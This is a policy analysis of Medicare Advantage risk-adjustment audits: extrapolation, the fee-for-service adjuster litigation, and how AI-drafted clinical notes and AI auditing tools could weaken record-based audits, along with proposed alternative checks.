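Suppose a contract has 20,000 members eligible for the sample, and CMS paid the plan $15,000 for each, or $300 million in total. CMS samples 200 of them and finds $180,000 in overpayments, which is 6% of the $3 million it paid for those 200. The plan repays $180,000 if CMS doesn't extrapolate. Extrapolation applies the 6% error rate to the full $300 million, which gives an estimated overpayment of $18 million.

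A different sample of 200 would give a somewhat different figure, so an auditor might collect only the lower limit of a confidence interval. If the standard deviation of the overpayments is $3,000, the lower limit of a 90% interval is

$900 − 1.645 × $3,000 ÷ √200 = $551 per member

Multiplying this by 20,000 members gives a repayment of $11.0 million. The table shows how the result would change if smaller samples had the same average and standard deviation.

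| Members sampled | Repayment without extrapolation | Repayment at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | $31,500 | $1.3 million |
| 50 | $45,000 | $4.0 million |
| 100 | $90,000 | $8.1 million |
| 200 | $180,000 | $11.0 million |

Collecting the lower limit protects the plan from an unlucky sample, but it usually recovers less than the plan owes. In its audit rule, CMS (2023) said it would use any statistically valid method suited to the audit, without committing to this or any other formula.

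Insurers object to the size of the multiplication. In a court brief, America's Health Insurance Plans and Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (2026) cite an inspector general's audit that turned about $165,000 in overpayments for sampled members into an estimate of $59 million, more than 350 times as much. The ratio alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because it depends mostly on how many members each sampled member represents (100 in the example above). Whether the sample was random and large enough is a better test of the estimate.

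### The fee-for-service adjuster

Some insurers also argued that extrapolated audits would leave them underpaid, because CMS calculates its payment rates from traditional Medicare diagnoses that nobody has audited in the same way. They asked for a fee-for-service adjuster, named for how traditional Medicare pays doctors, that would let a plan keep some payments for unsupported diagnoses to offset similar errors in the traditional Medicare data.

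Suppose a disease adds $6,000 a year to a patient's costs. In traditional Medicare, 100 people have the code for it, but 20 of them don't have the disease and cost nothing extra. The average extra cost per code is $4,800, so CMS pays plans that amount. A plan that also has 80 true codes and 20 false ones receives 100 × $4,800 = $480,000, which covers the extra cost of its 80 sick members (80 × $6,000). If CMS then audits the plan and takes back the money for the 20 false codes, the plan is left with $384,000, which is $96,000 less than the disease adds to its members' costs.

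The plan could still owe money after an adjuster was applied. If 30 of its 100 codes were false, its sick members would cost $420,000 and Medicare would have overpaid it by $60,000. The plan would have to repay $144,000 under an unadjusted audit and $60,000 with an ideal adjuster.

In 2012, CMS said it intended to use an adjuster and would set the amount after a study. The study, released in 2018, concluded that no adjuster was necessary. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Announces and Solicits Comments on Expanded RADV Audit Methodology* (2018), the study found that 40% or more of diagnoses on individual claims could be inaccurate, but that the median error rate for each HCC was only 2% per patient.

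The two rates can both be right because a patient needs only one record that supports the diagnosis. If 40% of claims lacked support at random, a patient with four claims for heart failure would have a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of having no supported claim. The patient-level rate could be higher than this because errors may not be random. For example, a doctor who mistakes an old stroke for a new one may repeat the mistake at every visit.

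Insurers and other commenters challenged the study. Their main complaints, according to Avalere's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV*, were that the data came from a review of procedure codes and medical necessity that did not use RADV methods, that the study underestimated the HCC error rates, and that CMS made a late adjustment that removed differences favoring the insurers. CMS disputed the criticism, but it did not rely on the study's findings in the 2023 rule.

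The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* now makes a legal argument instead, that a plan was never entitled to payment for an unsupported diagnosis, so CMS should recover the whole amount. The law requires "actuarial equivalence", meaning that CMS's payments should match what the same people would be expected to cost in traditional Medicare. But the government says this requirement governs how CMS sets its rates and doesn't excuse plans from returning improper payments. It also argues that if the rates are too low, an adjuster would be an unfair remedy because it would help only the plans CMS audits.

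The government also points to the 5.9% cut in risk scores that Congress requires, and says it would be strange if the same law made CMS return some of the money through its audits. In 2021, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar adjuster for the 60-day repayment rule. The judges found it "implausible" that unsupported codes in traditional Medicare significantly depressed payments to plans.

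America's Health Insurance Plans and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association reply that actuarial equivalence covers both building the payment model and applying it. They cite a professional standard under which actuaries should use reasonably consistent data for the two steps. They say CMS breaks this principle if it counts unsupported codes when it sets the rates and removes them when it audits a plan. They also say the 5.9% cut has a different purpose, to correct for plans recording conditions more completely than traditional Medicare does.

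The insurers' arithmetic is correct if the error rates are similar, but it leaves out the real diagnoses that traditional Medicare fails to record. Those omissions raise payments to plans, so a plan could have a valid claim to an adjuster and still be overpaid overall.

The government's fairness argument weakens as CMS audits more plans. If CMS audited every eligible contract, an adjuster would no longer benefit only a small audited group.

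The Blue Cross association has suggested auditing traditional Medicare's diagnoses in the same way as the plans', which would at least measure the error rate. The payment for the disease in the example would be only $120 too low if the rate were 2%, but $1,200 too low if it were 20%. The audit wouldn't settle whether the law requires an adjuster.

### The 2023 rule in court

In its 2023 rule, CMS provided for extrapolation starting with payment year 2018, rather than 2011 as it had originally proposed, and rejected the adjuster. Humana sued in Texas, arguing that rejecting the adjuster was unlawful, that CMS could not apply the rule to years as far back as 2018, and that CMS had changed its reasoning without giving the public a chance to comment.

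On September 25, 2025, the district court vacated (canceled) the rule on the third ground alone. Medicare law requires a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people can anticipate what to comment on. In 2018, CMS proposed rejecting the adjuster, partly because of its study. In 2023, it said that actuarial equivalence did not apply to the audits at all, and the court held that insurers could not reasonably have expected this. The court did not decide whether plans are entitled to an adjuster.

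The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit on November 21, 2025. It argues that both versions of the rule omitted the adjuster, and that the logical-outgrowth requirement applies to a rule's provisions rather than to the agency's reasons for them. It adds that CMS asked in 2019 for comments on how the part of the law containing the equivalence requirement should affect the proposal. The insurers' associations answer that this request didn't reveal CMS's new position, so commenters focused on the study.

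The appeal was still pending on May 27, 2026, when the associations filed their brief. A government victory would restore the rule, but the district court would presumably still have to consider Humana's other two claims. If the government loses, CMS can seek further comment and issue the rule again.

Meanwhile, CMS has designed its audits for 2020 so that it can extrapolate from them, but it says it hasn't decided whether to do so. An insurer with the example contract doesn't yet know whether it faces a bill for $180,000 or several million dollars.

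### More audits, years after the visit

In May 2025, four months before the Texas ruling, CMS announced that it would audit all eligible contracts in each newly audited payment year, increasing the number from about 60 to about 550. It also planned to expand its team of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September 2025. CMS said that increasing sample sizes from 35 members to as many as 200 would make its findings more reliable.

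CMS's completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5% to 8%. CMS cited federal estimates that plans overbill by about $17 billion a year, while the U.S. Department of Justice uses an estimate of more than $10 billion for unsupported diagnoses. Both amounts are far larger than what CMS could recover from sampled members alone.

CMS intended to clear its backlog of audits for 2018 through 2024 by early 2026, but the deadline for submitting 2020 records was August 2026. Plans were then looking for notes from visits six and a half to eight years earlier. In that time, a doctor may have retired or a clinic may have changed its record system, so a missing record is weaker evidence that the diagnosis was false.

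Recovering the money takes even longer. In early 2026, CMS still described recoveries from its audits of payments for 2011 to 2013 as coming soon, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans*. Those payments depended on visits between 2010 and 2012.

The gap should shrink if CMS keeps to its plan to start a new audit about every three months. The audit of 2024 payments would then begin around early 2027 and cover visits from 2023. Few doctors used AI scribes before 2023, so the audits have probably covered very few AI-drafted notes. A faulty coding tool that a clinic bought in 2024 could affect several years of payments before an auditor examined any of them, even if a coder could detect its mistakes from the record.

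### The November 2026 proposal

On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed changes to the RADV audits as part of a broader rule against health care fraud. CMS estimates that the changes would collect an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). In the stock market blog post *What the hell is happening to UnitedHealth?*, Mark (2026) writes that CMS wants to reopen records back to 2018, the first year for which the 2023 rule would have allowed extrapolation.

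The $9 billion estimate makes sense only if CMS extrapolates from its samples. Sampling 200 members from each of 550 contracts would cover 110,000 people. To recover $9 billion for those members alone, CMS would have to collect about $82,000 per member from the plans, several times what Medicare pays a plan for a typical member in a year.

Recovering $9 billion a year would also far exceed CMS's estimate for the 2023 rule, which was nearly $5 billion over a decade. If that estimate assumed about 60 audits a year, auditing nine times as many contracts would recover about $4.5 billion a year. To reach $9 billion, CMS would also have to recover about twice as much per contract. CMS's focus on members with suspicious diagnoses might explain some of the difference.

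CMS said the whole fraud package would save $90 billion over ten years (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*). Ten payment years of audits at $9 billion each would also total $90 billion, so the audits may account for most of the expected savings. But CMS has not yet collected anything under the proposal, and insurers are likely to challenge a final rule that allows extrapolation without an adjuster.

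The proposal could also give CMS a way around the Texas decision. The court objected to how CMS adopted its policy, and a new comment period would let CMS present its legal reasoning openly before issuing a final rule. Insurers could still argue that the policy itself is unlawful. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and CMS has not set a date for a final rule, according to EconoTimes' *UnitedHealth, Humana, CVS Shares Fall After CMS Audit Proposal* (2026).

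## Whether a record audit works when AI wrote the record

A RADV auditor checks whether a signed medical record documents a diagnosis, not whether the patient has the illness. Checking the record is nearly as good as checking for the illness when a doctor writes the note and someone else later picks the codes, because a coder's mistake leaves a mismatch between note and code. If one AI tool drafts the note and suggests the code, it can make the same mistake in both, and the auditor sees a match. CMS could then audit every plan, as it intends to, and find few errors even if many of the diagnoses were false.

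### A lower error rate with the same false codes

In this invented example, a plan submits 1,000 diagnoses, of which 850 are true and 150 are false. The medical records document all the true ones. Coders working from doctors' notes added 120 of the false ones, which the notes don't support. The other 30 are doctors' own mistakes, which they recorded in the notes. Auditors who read every record find only the 120 unsupported diagnoses, an error rate of 12%.

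The plan's doctors then start using a tool that drafts notes and suggests codes. The plan again submits 850 true diagnoses and 150 false ones, but the notes now support all but 15 of the false ones. Auditors find an error rate of 1.5%, while the true rate is still 15%. The last column of the table shows a plan whose diagnoses actually became more accurate.

| | Separate notes | AI-drafted notes | More accurate diagnoses |
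|---|---|---|---|
| True diagnoses | 850 | 850 | 985 |
| False, without support in the notes | 120 | 15 | 15 |
| False, with support in the notes | 30 | 135 | 0 |
| Error rate that auditors find | 12% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| True error rate | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

The error rate that auditors find is the true error rate multiplied by the share of false codes that lack support in the record. That was 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 before the doctors adopted the tool and 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 after. Auditors observe only the product, so they can't tell whether AI-drafted notes or more accurate diagnoses lowered it. A larger sample would measure the 1.5% more precisely but wouldn't show which of the two was responsible. If each code were worth $2,000, Medicare would have overpaid the plan by $300,000 both before and after the change, but the auditors would recover $240,000 before and $30,000 after.

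Notes and codes were never completely separate. Doctors copy old diagnoses from one note to the next (Togunwa and Platt, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*). A company can also teach its clinicians a loose definition of a diagnosis, as UnitedHealth did for opioid dependence. Some false codes have therefore always passed record audits, and AI drafting could raise their share.

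Auditors also rely heavily on wording. RACmonitor's *CMS Issues RADV Blueprint for Handling Flawed Documentation* gives the example of a doctor who writes "E10.65 Diabetes". The code means type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar, but the auditor goes by the word "diabetes" and reports type 2 diabetes without complications. A tool that wrote out the full description would remove this mismatch, even if the description was wrong.

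RADV results can't yet show how large the problem is, because even the newest audit, which began in September 2026, covers visits from 2023, before AI scribes were common. Plans have until February 5, 2027 to submit records for it, according to CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). Neither the coding guidelines nor CMS's instructions to reviewers make an exception for AI-drafted notes, according to HCC Buddy's *AI-Generated Notes Still Need Coder QA Before You Keep the HCC* (2026).

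### Omissions and inventions in AI-drafted notes

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no problems. They also report that 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% misused something that was said (a draft could have more than one kind of error). One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another gave a history of osteoporosis without any evidence.

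The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later. They could have missed mistakes in details they had forgotten.

A June 2026 evaluation in *Annals of Internal Medicine* also points to omissions. It compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes by 18 people, all based on recordings of the same five simulated visits. The AI notes scored lower on all ten quality measures, with thoroughness among the largest gaps, according to HCC Buddy. The human note-takers did not face the time pressure of a real clinic, which probably helped them. Ekstrom also reports that omissions were frequent in the few available error analyses and that accuracy fell as visits became more complex. Complex visits matter most for risk scores because those patients have the most conditions to code.

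Even if AI drafts omit more than they invent, they may not lower the number of codes on balance. Many omissions have nothing to do with a diagnosis, such as a missing discussion of home safety in one of the Davis drafts. Others make a patient look sicker. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, described drafts that left out symptoms the patient had denied and dropped words like "possibly". One clinician said that without an explicit statement that tests were meant to confirm a diagnosis, the draft "writes the diagnosis as confirmed". An auditor who reads that draft will see a confirmed illness instead of a suspected one, which the coding rules would exclude.

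Health systems also have more reason to restore missing diagnoses than to remove false ones. HCC Buddy advises coders to compare each AI note with the conditions coded the year before, and to ask the doctor about any that are missing. Suppose 100 drafts leave out 18 true diagnoses and add 11 false ones. Without corrections, the notes list seven fewer diagnoses than they should. If coders' comparisons restore 15 of the missing diagnoses and doctors delete five of the false ones, the signed notes list three more diagnoses than they should, and six of the diagnoses listed are false.

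HCC Buddy argues that a coder can at least catch an invented diagnosis, because nothing else in the note will support it. This works if the draft adds only the name of a disease, but may not if it also invents an examination or part of the patient's history. UTHealth Houston's *Trust but verify*, a compliance presentation, gives the example of a note recording a normal heart examination that never took place. Clinicians at Irvine described a draft that assigned a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. If the doctor had signed it, a coder with only the note would have had little reason to doubt the transplant.

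### How closely doctors check the drafts

A careful doctor would remove most of these mistakes before signing. In the 960 Davis notes for which the scribe's vendor had editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors.

The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors got through. An unedited draft may have been correct, and a doctor who rewrites half a note for style may still miss a wrong diagnosis. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, some clinicians found the drafts accurate and detailed, while others found them full of errors and spent much of the time they had saved on proofreading.

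Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians, and 17 said they edited drafts to keep the record accurate. These clinicians may be more careful than average, since most were frequent users who agreed to a 45-minute interview about editing. They also could describe only mistakes they had noticed.

Twenty-five of the 30 said they edited for coding, legal or evidentiary reasons, and such edits can make a patient look less sick or sicker. Some clinicians added "likely" to a diagnosis that the draft had presented as certain. One specialist described documenting patients' severity so that, when reviewers compare observed and expected deaths, "our expected mortality is appropriate". Documenting severity may correct a real omission, but the doctor may also be trying to improve the hospital's O/E ratio, so a doctor's review of a draft isn't purely a check on the software.

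Togunwa and Platt report that notes made with older speech-recognition software had errors in 7% to 10% of words, and that clinically significant errors remained after clinicians reviewed them. They expect mistakes by AI scribes to be more uniform than human ones and harder to notice. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) also reports that these mistakes are hard to detect. Ekstrom is more cautious, noting that clinicians can rely too much on automated recommendations but that researchers don't yet know whether the same happens with an AI-written account of a visit.

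None of these studies measured the share of false diagnoses that remain in the record, along with text supporting them, after the doctor's review. That share matters most for an audit. It is 90% (135 of 150) in the invented example, but the real figure could be much lower.

### The HouseCalls review

UnitedHealth's review of HouseCalls, its home-visit program, shows how much a high rate of support can leave unanswered, even without AI. The consulting firm FTI randomly sampled 200 visits from 2025, which had produced 494 HCCs. The visit records supported all but 17 of these (96.6%). UnitedHealth then looked for other evidence on those 17, and FTI accepted 12 of them after checking medical records and paid claims. With those 12 included, UnitedHealth Group's *Risk Assessment Report and Context* reports that 99% of the diagnoses had support.

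Because the sample was random, the 96.6% is better evidence about HouseCalls as a whole than the inspector general's audits of high-risk diagnoses are about a whole plan. Allowing for sampling error, about 2% to 5% of all HouseCalls diagnoses lacked support in the visit record. If clinicians had been submitting large numbers of codes that their notes didn't support, FTI would probably have found out, even though UnitedHealth was paying for the review.

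Of the UnitedHealth comparison figures that Becker's lists, the most relevant is CMS's finding that records failed to support 9.4% of HCCs across Medicare Advantage in 2023. HouseCalls did much better, which isn't surprising because recording a member's conditions is a main purpose of a home visit, while a doctor in a clinic may be writing about a sore throat.

The 99% figure is weaker evidence. FTI looked beyond the visit records only for the 17 diagnoses that had failed, not the 477 that had passed, so the second look could only improve the result. Paid claims also wouldn't help a plan in a RADV audit, because CMS's *Contract-Level RADV Medical Record Reviewer Guidance* (2020) lists claim forms among the documents that reviewers can't accept.

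Neither figure shows how many of the diagnoses were true. FTI compared each code with the note from the same home visit, so a clinician's mistake could appear in both. If notes fail to support 80% of false codes, as in the first column of the earlier table, an unsupported rate of 3.4% implies that about 4% of the diagnoses were false. If notes fail to support only 10% of false codes, as in the second column, the same rate implies that 34% were false. The 80% and 10% figures come from an invented example and aren't estimates for HouseCalls, but FTI's review is consistent with both.

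The health economist Paul Jacobs made a related criticism to Payer Perspectives, pointing out that FTI did not use records from the offices and hospitals where patients usually get care. The inspector general reported in 2024 that Medicare's 2023 payments to plans included about $7.5 billion for diagnoses that came only from health risk assessments and related chart reviews. UnitedHealth received $3.7 billion of this, according to Healthcare Dive. UnitedHealth now has a team that arranges follow-up care when a home visit finds a new or worsening condition. If those patients' own doctors then confirmed and treated the diagnoses, that would be better evidence than the visit notes.

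Other companies' home visits have led to legal claims over diagnoses that clinicians did record. The Justice Department alleged in its complaint against Matrix that nurse practitioners worked without patients' full medical histories and that Matrix staff later urged them to add diagnoses they had "missed". Cigna paid $172 million in 2023 to settle a suit over diagnoses that allegedly rested only on home assessments, according to KFF Health News.

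### What clinical validation adds

Clinical validation comes closer to checking whether the patient had the illness. If a note lists "acute kidney injury", a coder checks that an acceptable clinician wrote it. A nurse or doctor doing clinical validation would also check whether the patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, rose enough to meet the definition. If it barely rose, the diagnosis would fail clinical validation even though it passed the coder's check. FTI did not clinically validate the HouseCalls diagnoses, and RADV auditors don't do clinical validation either.

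Insurers already use clinical validation on hospital bills. The Blue Cross plan that rejected more than 80% of one hospital system's anemia codes checked them against clinical criteria. AHDAM, an association for people who work on denied claims and appeals, teaches hospitals to distinguish clinical validation denials from coding denials because the two require different evidence.

An audit's result depends on which definition of the diagnosis the reviewer uses, so two reviewers with different criteria can disagree about a patient even if both read the chart correctly. AHDAM warns hospitals that if their contract with an insurer names the criteria for a diagnosis, an appeal based on other criteria will probably fail.

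AI-drafted notes also weaken clinical validation, though less than they weaken a coding audit. A reviewer can still check some diagnoses against laboratory results, such as creatinine, that don't depend on the note. But the evidence for depression or early dementia is largely what the patient said and how the clinician described it. If an AI draft lists symptoms that support the diagnosis but that the patient didn't have, a clinical reviewer who has only that note will probably approve the diagnosis.

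### When the AI draft is the better record

A doctor who writes notes at the end of the day relies on memory and may copy text from an earlier visit. A draft that an AI scribe produces from a recording alone should at least reflect what people said that day. If nobody mentioned the patient's old stroke, the draft should leave it out, whereas copied text might present it as current. This advantage shrinks when the scribe also uses earlier notes, as Abridge's does.

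Some direct comparisons favor AI. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored a clinician's note and an AI note for each of 18 outpatient visits. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 out of 5, against 3.94) but slightly less accurate (4.67, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could be chance. If it is real, it is awkward for an auditor, because the less accurate notes are also fuller, and fuller notes support more codes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which AI notes and human scribes' notes scored about the same for adults, but the AI notes scored lower for children.

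An AI scribe also works from a recording of the visit. If the health system keeps that recording, an auditor could compare the note with the conversation. Auditors rarely had anything similar to check handwritten or dictated notes against.

Uniform mistakes may be easier to see in bulk data than in a single note. Suppose a group of clinics has 100,000 patients, 8,000 of whom have a code for chronic lung disease, and a new tool wrongly adds the code for 1,000 more. Each of the 1,000 records looks normal, but the number of patients with the diagnosis has jumped by an eighth soon after the clinics installed the tool. It would be another warning sign if the clinics deleted almost no diagnoses. RAAPID, which sells audit software to health plans, tells them that programs that only add diagnoses draw enforcement attention. The jump would help an auditor decide which records to check, but it wouldn't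 show which codes were false, or even that any were, since a tool that correctly found 1,000 missed cases would cause the same jump.

### AI on the auditors' side

CMS wants to use AI in its own reviews. In May 2025, it said that it would use software to flag unsupported diagnoses and that human coders would verify them. In the Federal Register (2026), it asked which AI products best help coders with large volumes of records, how to prevent fabricated output, and how to present the products' recommendations to reviewers.

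The human check protects a plan if the software wrongly flags a good diagnosis. To protect Medicare from bad diagnoses that the software misses, coders would also have to read some of the records it didn't flag. A coder who sees the software's answer first may come to rely on it, just as a doctor may rely on a draft.

An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the coding tools it checks. Suppose a coding tool produces 150 false diagnoses, and an AI auditor misses 20% of false diagnoses in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, the auditor passes about 30 of the 150. If they use similar language models and tend to misread the same kinds of passages, the auditor could pass 100 or more. CMS could reduce this overlap by auditing with a different kind of model from the one that suggested the codes.

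But a different model would help only when the coding tool has misread a note. If the note itself is wrong, human and software auditors all read the same wrong text.

The overlap between real auditing tools and coding tools is unknown, and the usual way of testing auditing tools wouldn't reveal it. If CMS scored an AI auditor by how often it agreed with experienced coders, passing a false but well-documented diagnosis would count as correct, because the coders would pass it too. CMS would need test records for patients whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed or ruled out by other means.

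AI could improve on human coders by reading far more of each patient's history. A program could notice that one note mentions diabetes while years of laboratory results show normal blood sugar. It could rarely do this in a RADV audit, because auditors see only the few records that the plan chooses to send.

### Errors that RADV still catches

A RADV audit can still catch a diagnosis that lacks the required paperwork, such as a signed note from a visit in the right year, even when AI drafts the notes.

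Auditors can also catch a code that the note doesn't fully support, such as a code for a new stroke when the doctor wrote about an old one. These errors still matter because plans get many of their codes by searching existing records. A chart-review program that misreads an old note doesn't change it, so the auditor can still check the code against separate evidence. Record reviews that target suspicious diagnoses, as the inspector general's audits do, can still find many errors.

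RADV reviewers can sometimes see how a diagnosis got into the record. According to Norwood's *What does the RADV Medical Record Reviewer Guidance say about physician queries?*, they check that queries, the questions that documentation staff send to doctors, cite clinical evidence, but only when the query is part of the permanent record. The reviewers' instructions date from January 2020, before AI scribes were in common use.

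RADV is least useful when a patient doesn't have an illness but a signed note describes it convincingly. It also can't measure omissions, because auditors start from the HCCs a plan submitted, not the patient's actual conditions. RADV covers only payments to Medicare Advantage plans, so a hospital that lowers its O/E ratio with diagnoses from an AI-drafted note will not have to defend them in a RADV audit.

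## Checks that use data the coding tool cannot write

If Medicare judges a hospital or pays a plan by comparing outcomes or costs with a prediction, the hospital or plan shouldn't be able to write the data behind the prediction. Businesses follow a similar rule when they bar the person who approves payments from keeping the books. Medicine can't follow it completely, because the people who treat a patient have to record what is wrong. But a coding tool can't change the evidence about a patient's health that comes from a laboratory machine, a pharmacy or the patient. RADV audits, which CMS proposed to revise in November, use little of this evidence.

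### Predicting outcomes from blood tests and vital signs

Medicare already has two hospital measures that use such evidence, one for readmissions and one for deaths. Both cover patients across the whole hospital rather than only those with a single condition. CMS calls them hybrid measures because they combine claims with vital signs and laboratory results from hospitals' electronic records, according to a CMS statement posted on omb.report. CMS asks hospitals for six vital signs and seven laboratory results for the readmission measure, and four vital signs and six laboratory results for the mortality measure, according to its *2028 Results Reporting Key Dates and Resources*.

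In the kidney example, Hospital A's ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.72 when it began coding mild kidney disease. If the model instead used blood tests for creatinine, and the results sorted patients perfectly into severe, mild and no disease, it would predict risks of 10%, 4% and 1% respectively. Each hospital would have 220 expected deaths and a ratio of 1.00, however it coded. Refitting the model would reduce the code's weight to zero, because the code would add no information to the test result.

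Real tests don't sort patients this well. A creatinine result doesn't show whether a patient has dementia or whether a cancer has spread, so a model would still need codes for those conditions. The hybrid measures still use claims, so a coding tool could raise their predictions. Removing all the codes could be unfair to a cancer center, whose patients are often much sicker than their blood tests suggest.

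Using fewer codes would probably reduce a model's accuracy more for some outcomes than for others. The readmission models of Sukul and colleagues lost little accuracy without any condition categories, partly because they predicted readmission poorly to begin with. Krumholz and colleagues' results suggest that death predictions rely more on the hospital's own codes, so test results would have to replace more information. Neither team tested the hybrid models. CMS could test them by fitting them to the same admissions with codes alone, clinical data alone and both, then publishing the three C statistics. A slightly less accurate model could still compare hospitals more fairly if hospitals had less power to change its predictions.

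The first year for which hospitals had to report the data was originally going to begin in July 2023, but CMS reversed that requirement in fall 2024, according to Medisolv, which sells quality-reporting software. CMS moved the first mandatory year to July 2025 through June 2026, with the data due by October 1, 2026. Hospitals must now report clinical data for at least 70% of discharges, down from 90%. They can leave out up to two laboratory results and two vital signs, according to Quality Reporting Center. A hospital that doesn't meet the requirements loses a quarter of its annual payment increase.

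That penalty is for failing to report, not for having too many deaths or readmissions. The mortality measures that affect payment still depend on diagnosis codes. CMS's summary of its July 2026 changes to five of them doesn't mention test results or vital signs.

Withholding test results could also give hospitals a new way to raise predicted risk. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with an average risk of death of 3%, or 30 expected deaths. The 300 healthiest have a risk of 1%. If the hospital withheld their test results and CMS filled the gaps with average values, the model might give them a 3% risk. Expected deaths would rise to 36, and an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.00 would fall to 0.83. CMS could guard against this by checking whether patients with missing data are healthier than the rest. It would also need to use results from tests done on arrival, so that they don't reflect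 later complications.

### Comparing diagnoses with treatment

Pharmacy claims and test results can also show which new diagnoses are worth checking. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with a diabetes code, and 700 of them fill a prescription for a diabetes drug. After the clinic buys a coding tool, 1,200 patients have the code and 720 of them fill a prescription. Only 20 of the 200 added patients (10%) fill such a prescription, compared with 70% of the original group.

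Blood sugar results can help show whether the added patients have mild diabetes that they control through diet or don't have diabetes. If 150 of the 180 untreated patients have results in the diabetic range, the tool has mostly found real illness. If only 20 do, most of its new codes are probably wrong.

This check needs no new data, so an analyst can run it on every patient instead of a small sample. But it works poorly for conditions such as depression that have no laboratory test, and a prescription may not confirm a diagnosis because some drugs treat more than one condition. A patient may also go without treatment because of its cost. If CMS automatically deleted every untreated diagnosis, it would underpay plans that enroll people who struggle to get care. Using a mismatch as a reason to examine the patient's case would be safer.

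KFF describes a more ambitious use of these data, adding drug claims, clinical data from electronic records and patients' survey answers to the payment model itself. KFF suggests this as a remedy for favorable selection, but it could also reduce the weight of diagnosis codes. Survey answers are especially hard for a coding tool to influence. Prescription data are riskier, because if a cheap drug raised a plan's payment, the plan would have a reason to encourage prescriptions that patients don't need, which could do more harm than an unnecessary code.

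### Keeping some of the recordings

Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note, to catch a drift toward "chart-stuffing". Such an audit would catch a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, or an AI draft that assigned a spouse's illness to the patient. Ekstrom suggests checking first how accurately an AI scribe transcribes different languages, accents and dialects, then whether it attributes each statement to the right speaker, and finally whether the note leaves out anything important. Ekstrom considers this feasible with existing tools.

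The sample can be small. If 1% of a clinic's notes contained an invented diagnosis, 300 randomly chosen notes would include at least one such note about 95% of the time, so reviewers who found none could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. At 20 minutes a visit, they would need to listen to 100 hours of audio.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Patients say things about their families, money and sex lives that a doctor would never write down, and some might say less if they thought an auditor could listen. RADV audits happen years after a visit, and keeping every recording that long would create a large archive that hackers could steal and lawyers could demand in malpractice suits.

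A clinic could avoid most of this by keeping recordings only until the doctor signs the note. An outside auditor would then choose a random sample, and the clinic would delete the rest. Doctors shouldn't know in advance which visits the auditor will choose, because they might edit those notes more carefully. Dai and colleagues advise clinicians to tell patients in plain language that an AI assistant is recording. Patients should also know if someone outside the clinic may hear the recording.

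An audio check can't confirm that a diagnosis is correct. If a doctor wrongly tells a patient "you have heart failure," the recording will still match the note. The check can also make a correct note look unsupported, since a doctor may read a test result or examine a patient without describing the findings aloud. And it can't test diagnoses from chart reviews or most hospital documentation prompts, which involve no recorded conversation.

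### Labeling what the software suggested

Dai and colleagues also suggest that policymakers and large health systems require disclosure of AI-drafted content and certify tools that meet documentation standards. A label on each diagnosis in the claim would be more informative than a label on the note, which would become less useful as AI came to draft most notes. MedPAC could use the diagnosis labels to estimate what software-suggested codes cost Medicare, as it already does for chart reviews. Auditors could also compare the error rates of labeled and unlabeled codes.

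The label alone wouldn't stop anyone from submitting a false code. A doctor could also see a suggestion and type the diagnosis by hand instead of clicking to accept it, so that it looked like the doctor's own idea. The software would therefore need to log every suggestion it displayed and what the doctor did next. It should also log suggested deletions, which would show whether the buyer had switched them off.

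A log that the hospital or vendor can edit has the same weakness as the medical record. An outside organization could hold a copy that neither can change. A large health system could arrange this fairly cheaply, but a small clinic would depend on its vendor to provide it.

### Examining the patients again

The most direct check is for independent clinicians to examine a random sample of patients without seeing their codes. The sample should include people without a code for the condition, so that the clinicians can find missing codes as well as false ones.

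Suppose a plan has 10,000 members, 2,000 of whom have a code for chronic lung disease. Examiners test 200 members with the code and 200 without it. They find that 15% of the coded group don't have the disease and 5% of the uncoded group do. That implies 300 false codes (2,000 × 0.15) and 400 missed cases (8,000 × 0.05), so about 2,100 members have the disease, slightly more than the plan recorded. An audit of only the coded members would have suggested that the plan overstated how common the disease was.

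The estimate of missed cases is less precise. With 200 people examined, the 5% could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, or 160 to 640 members. Examiners would need a larger sample to measure omissions well. They would also have to examine people in traditional Medicare if CMS wanted to know how much of the coding gap came from doctors there missing illness.

Re-examining patients costs more than reading their charts and is a greater burden on them. People who agree to it may be healthier than those who refuse. Re-examination works better for lasting conditions than for pneumonia or acute kidney injury, which may leave no trace a few months later. Its greatest weakness for mortality ratios is that reviewers cannot re-examine patients who died, whose codes may have raised expected deaths the most. For those patients, reviewers would have to rely on stored test results and scans.

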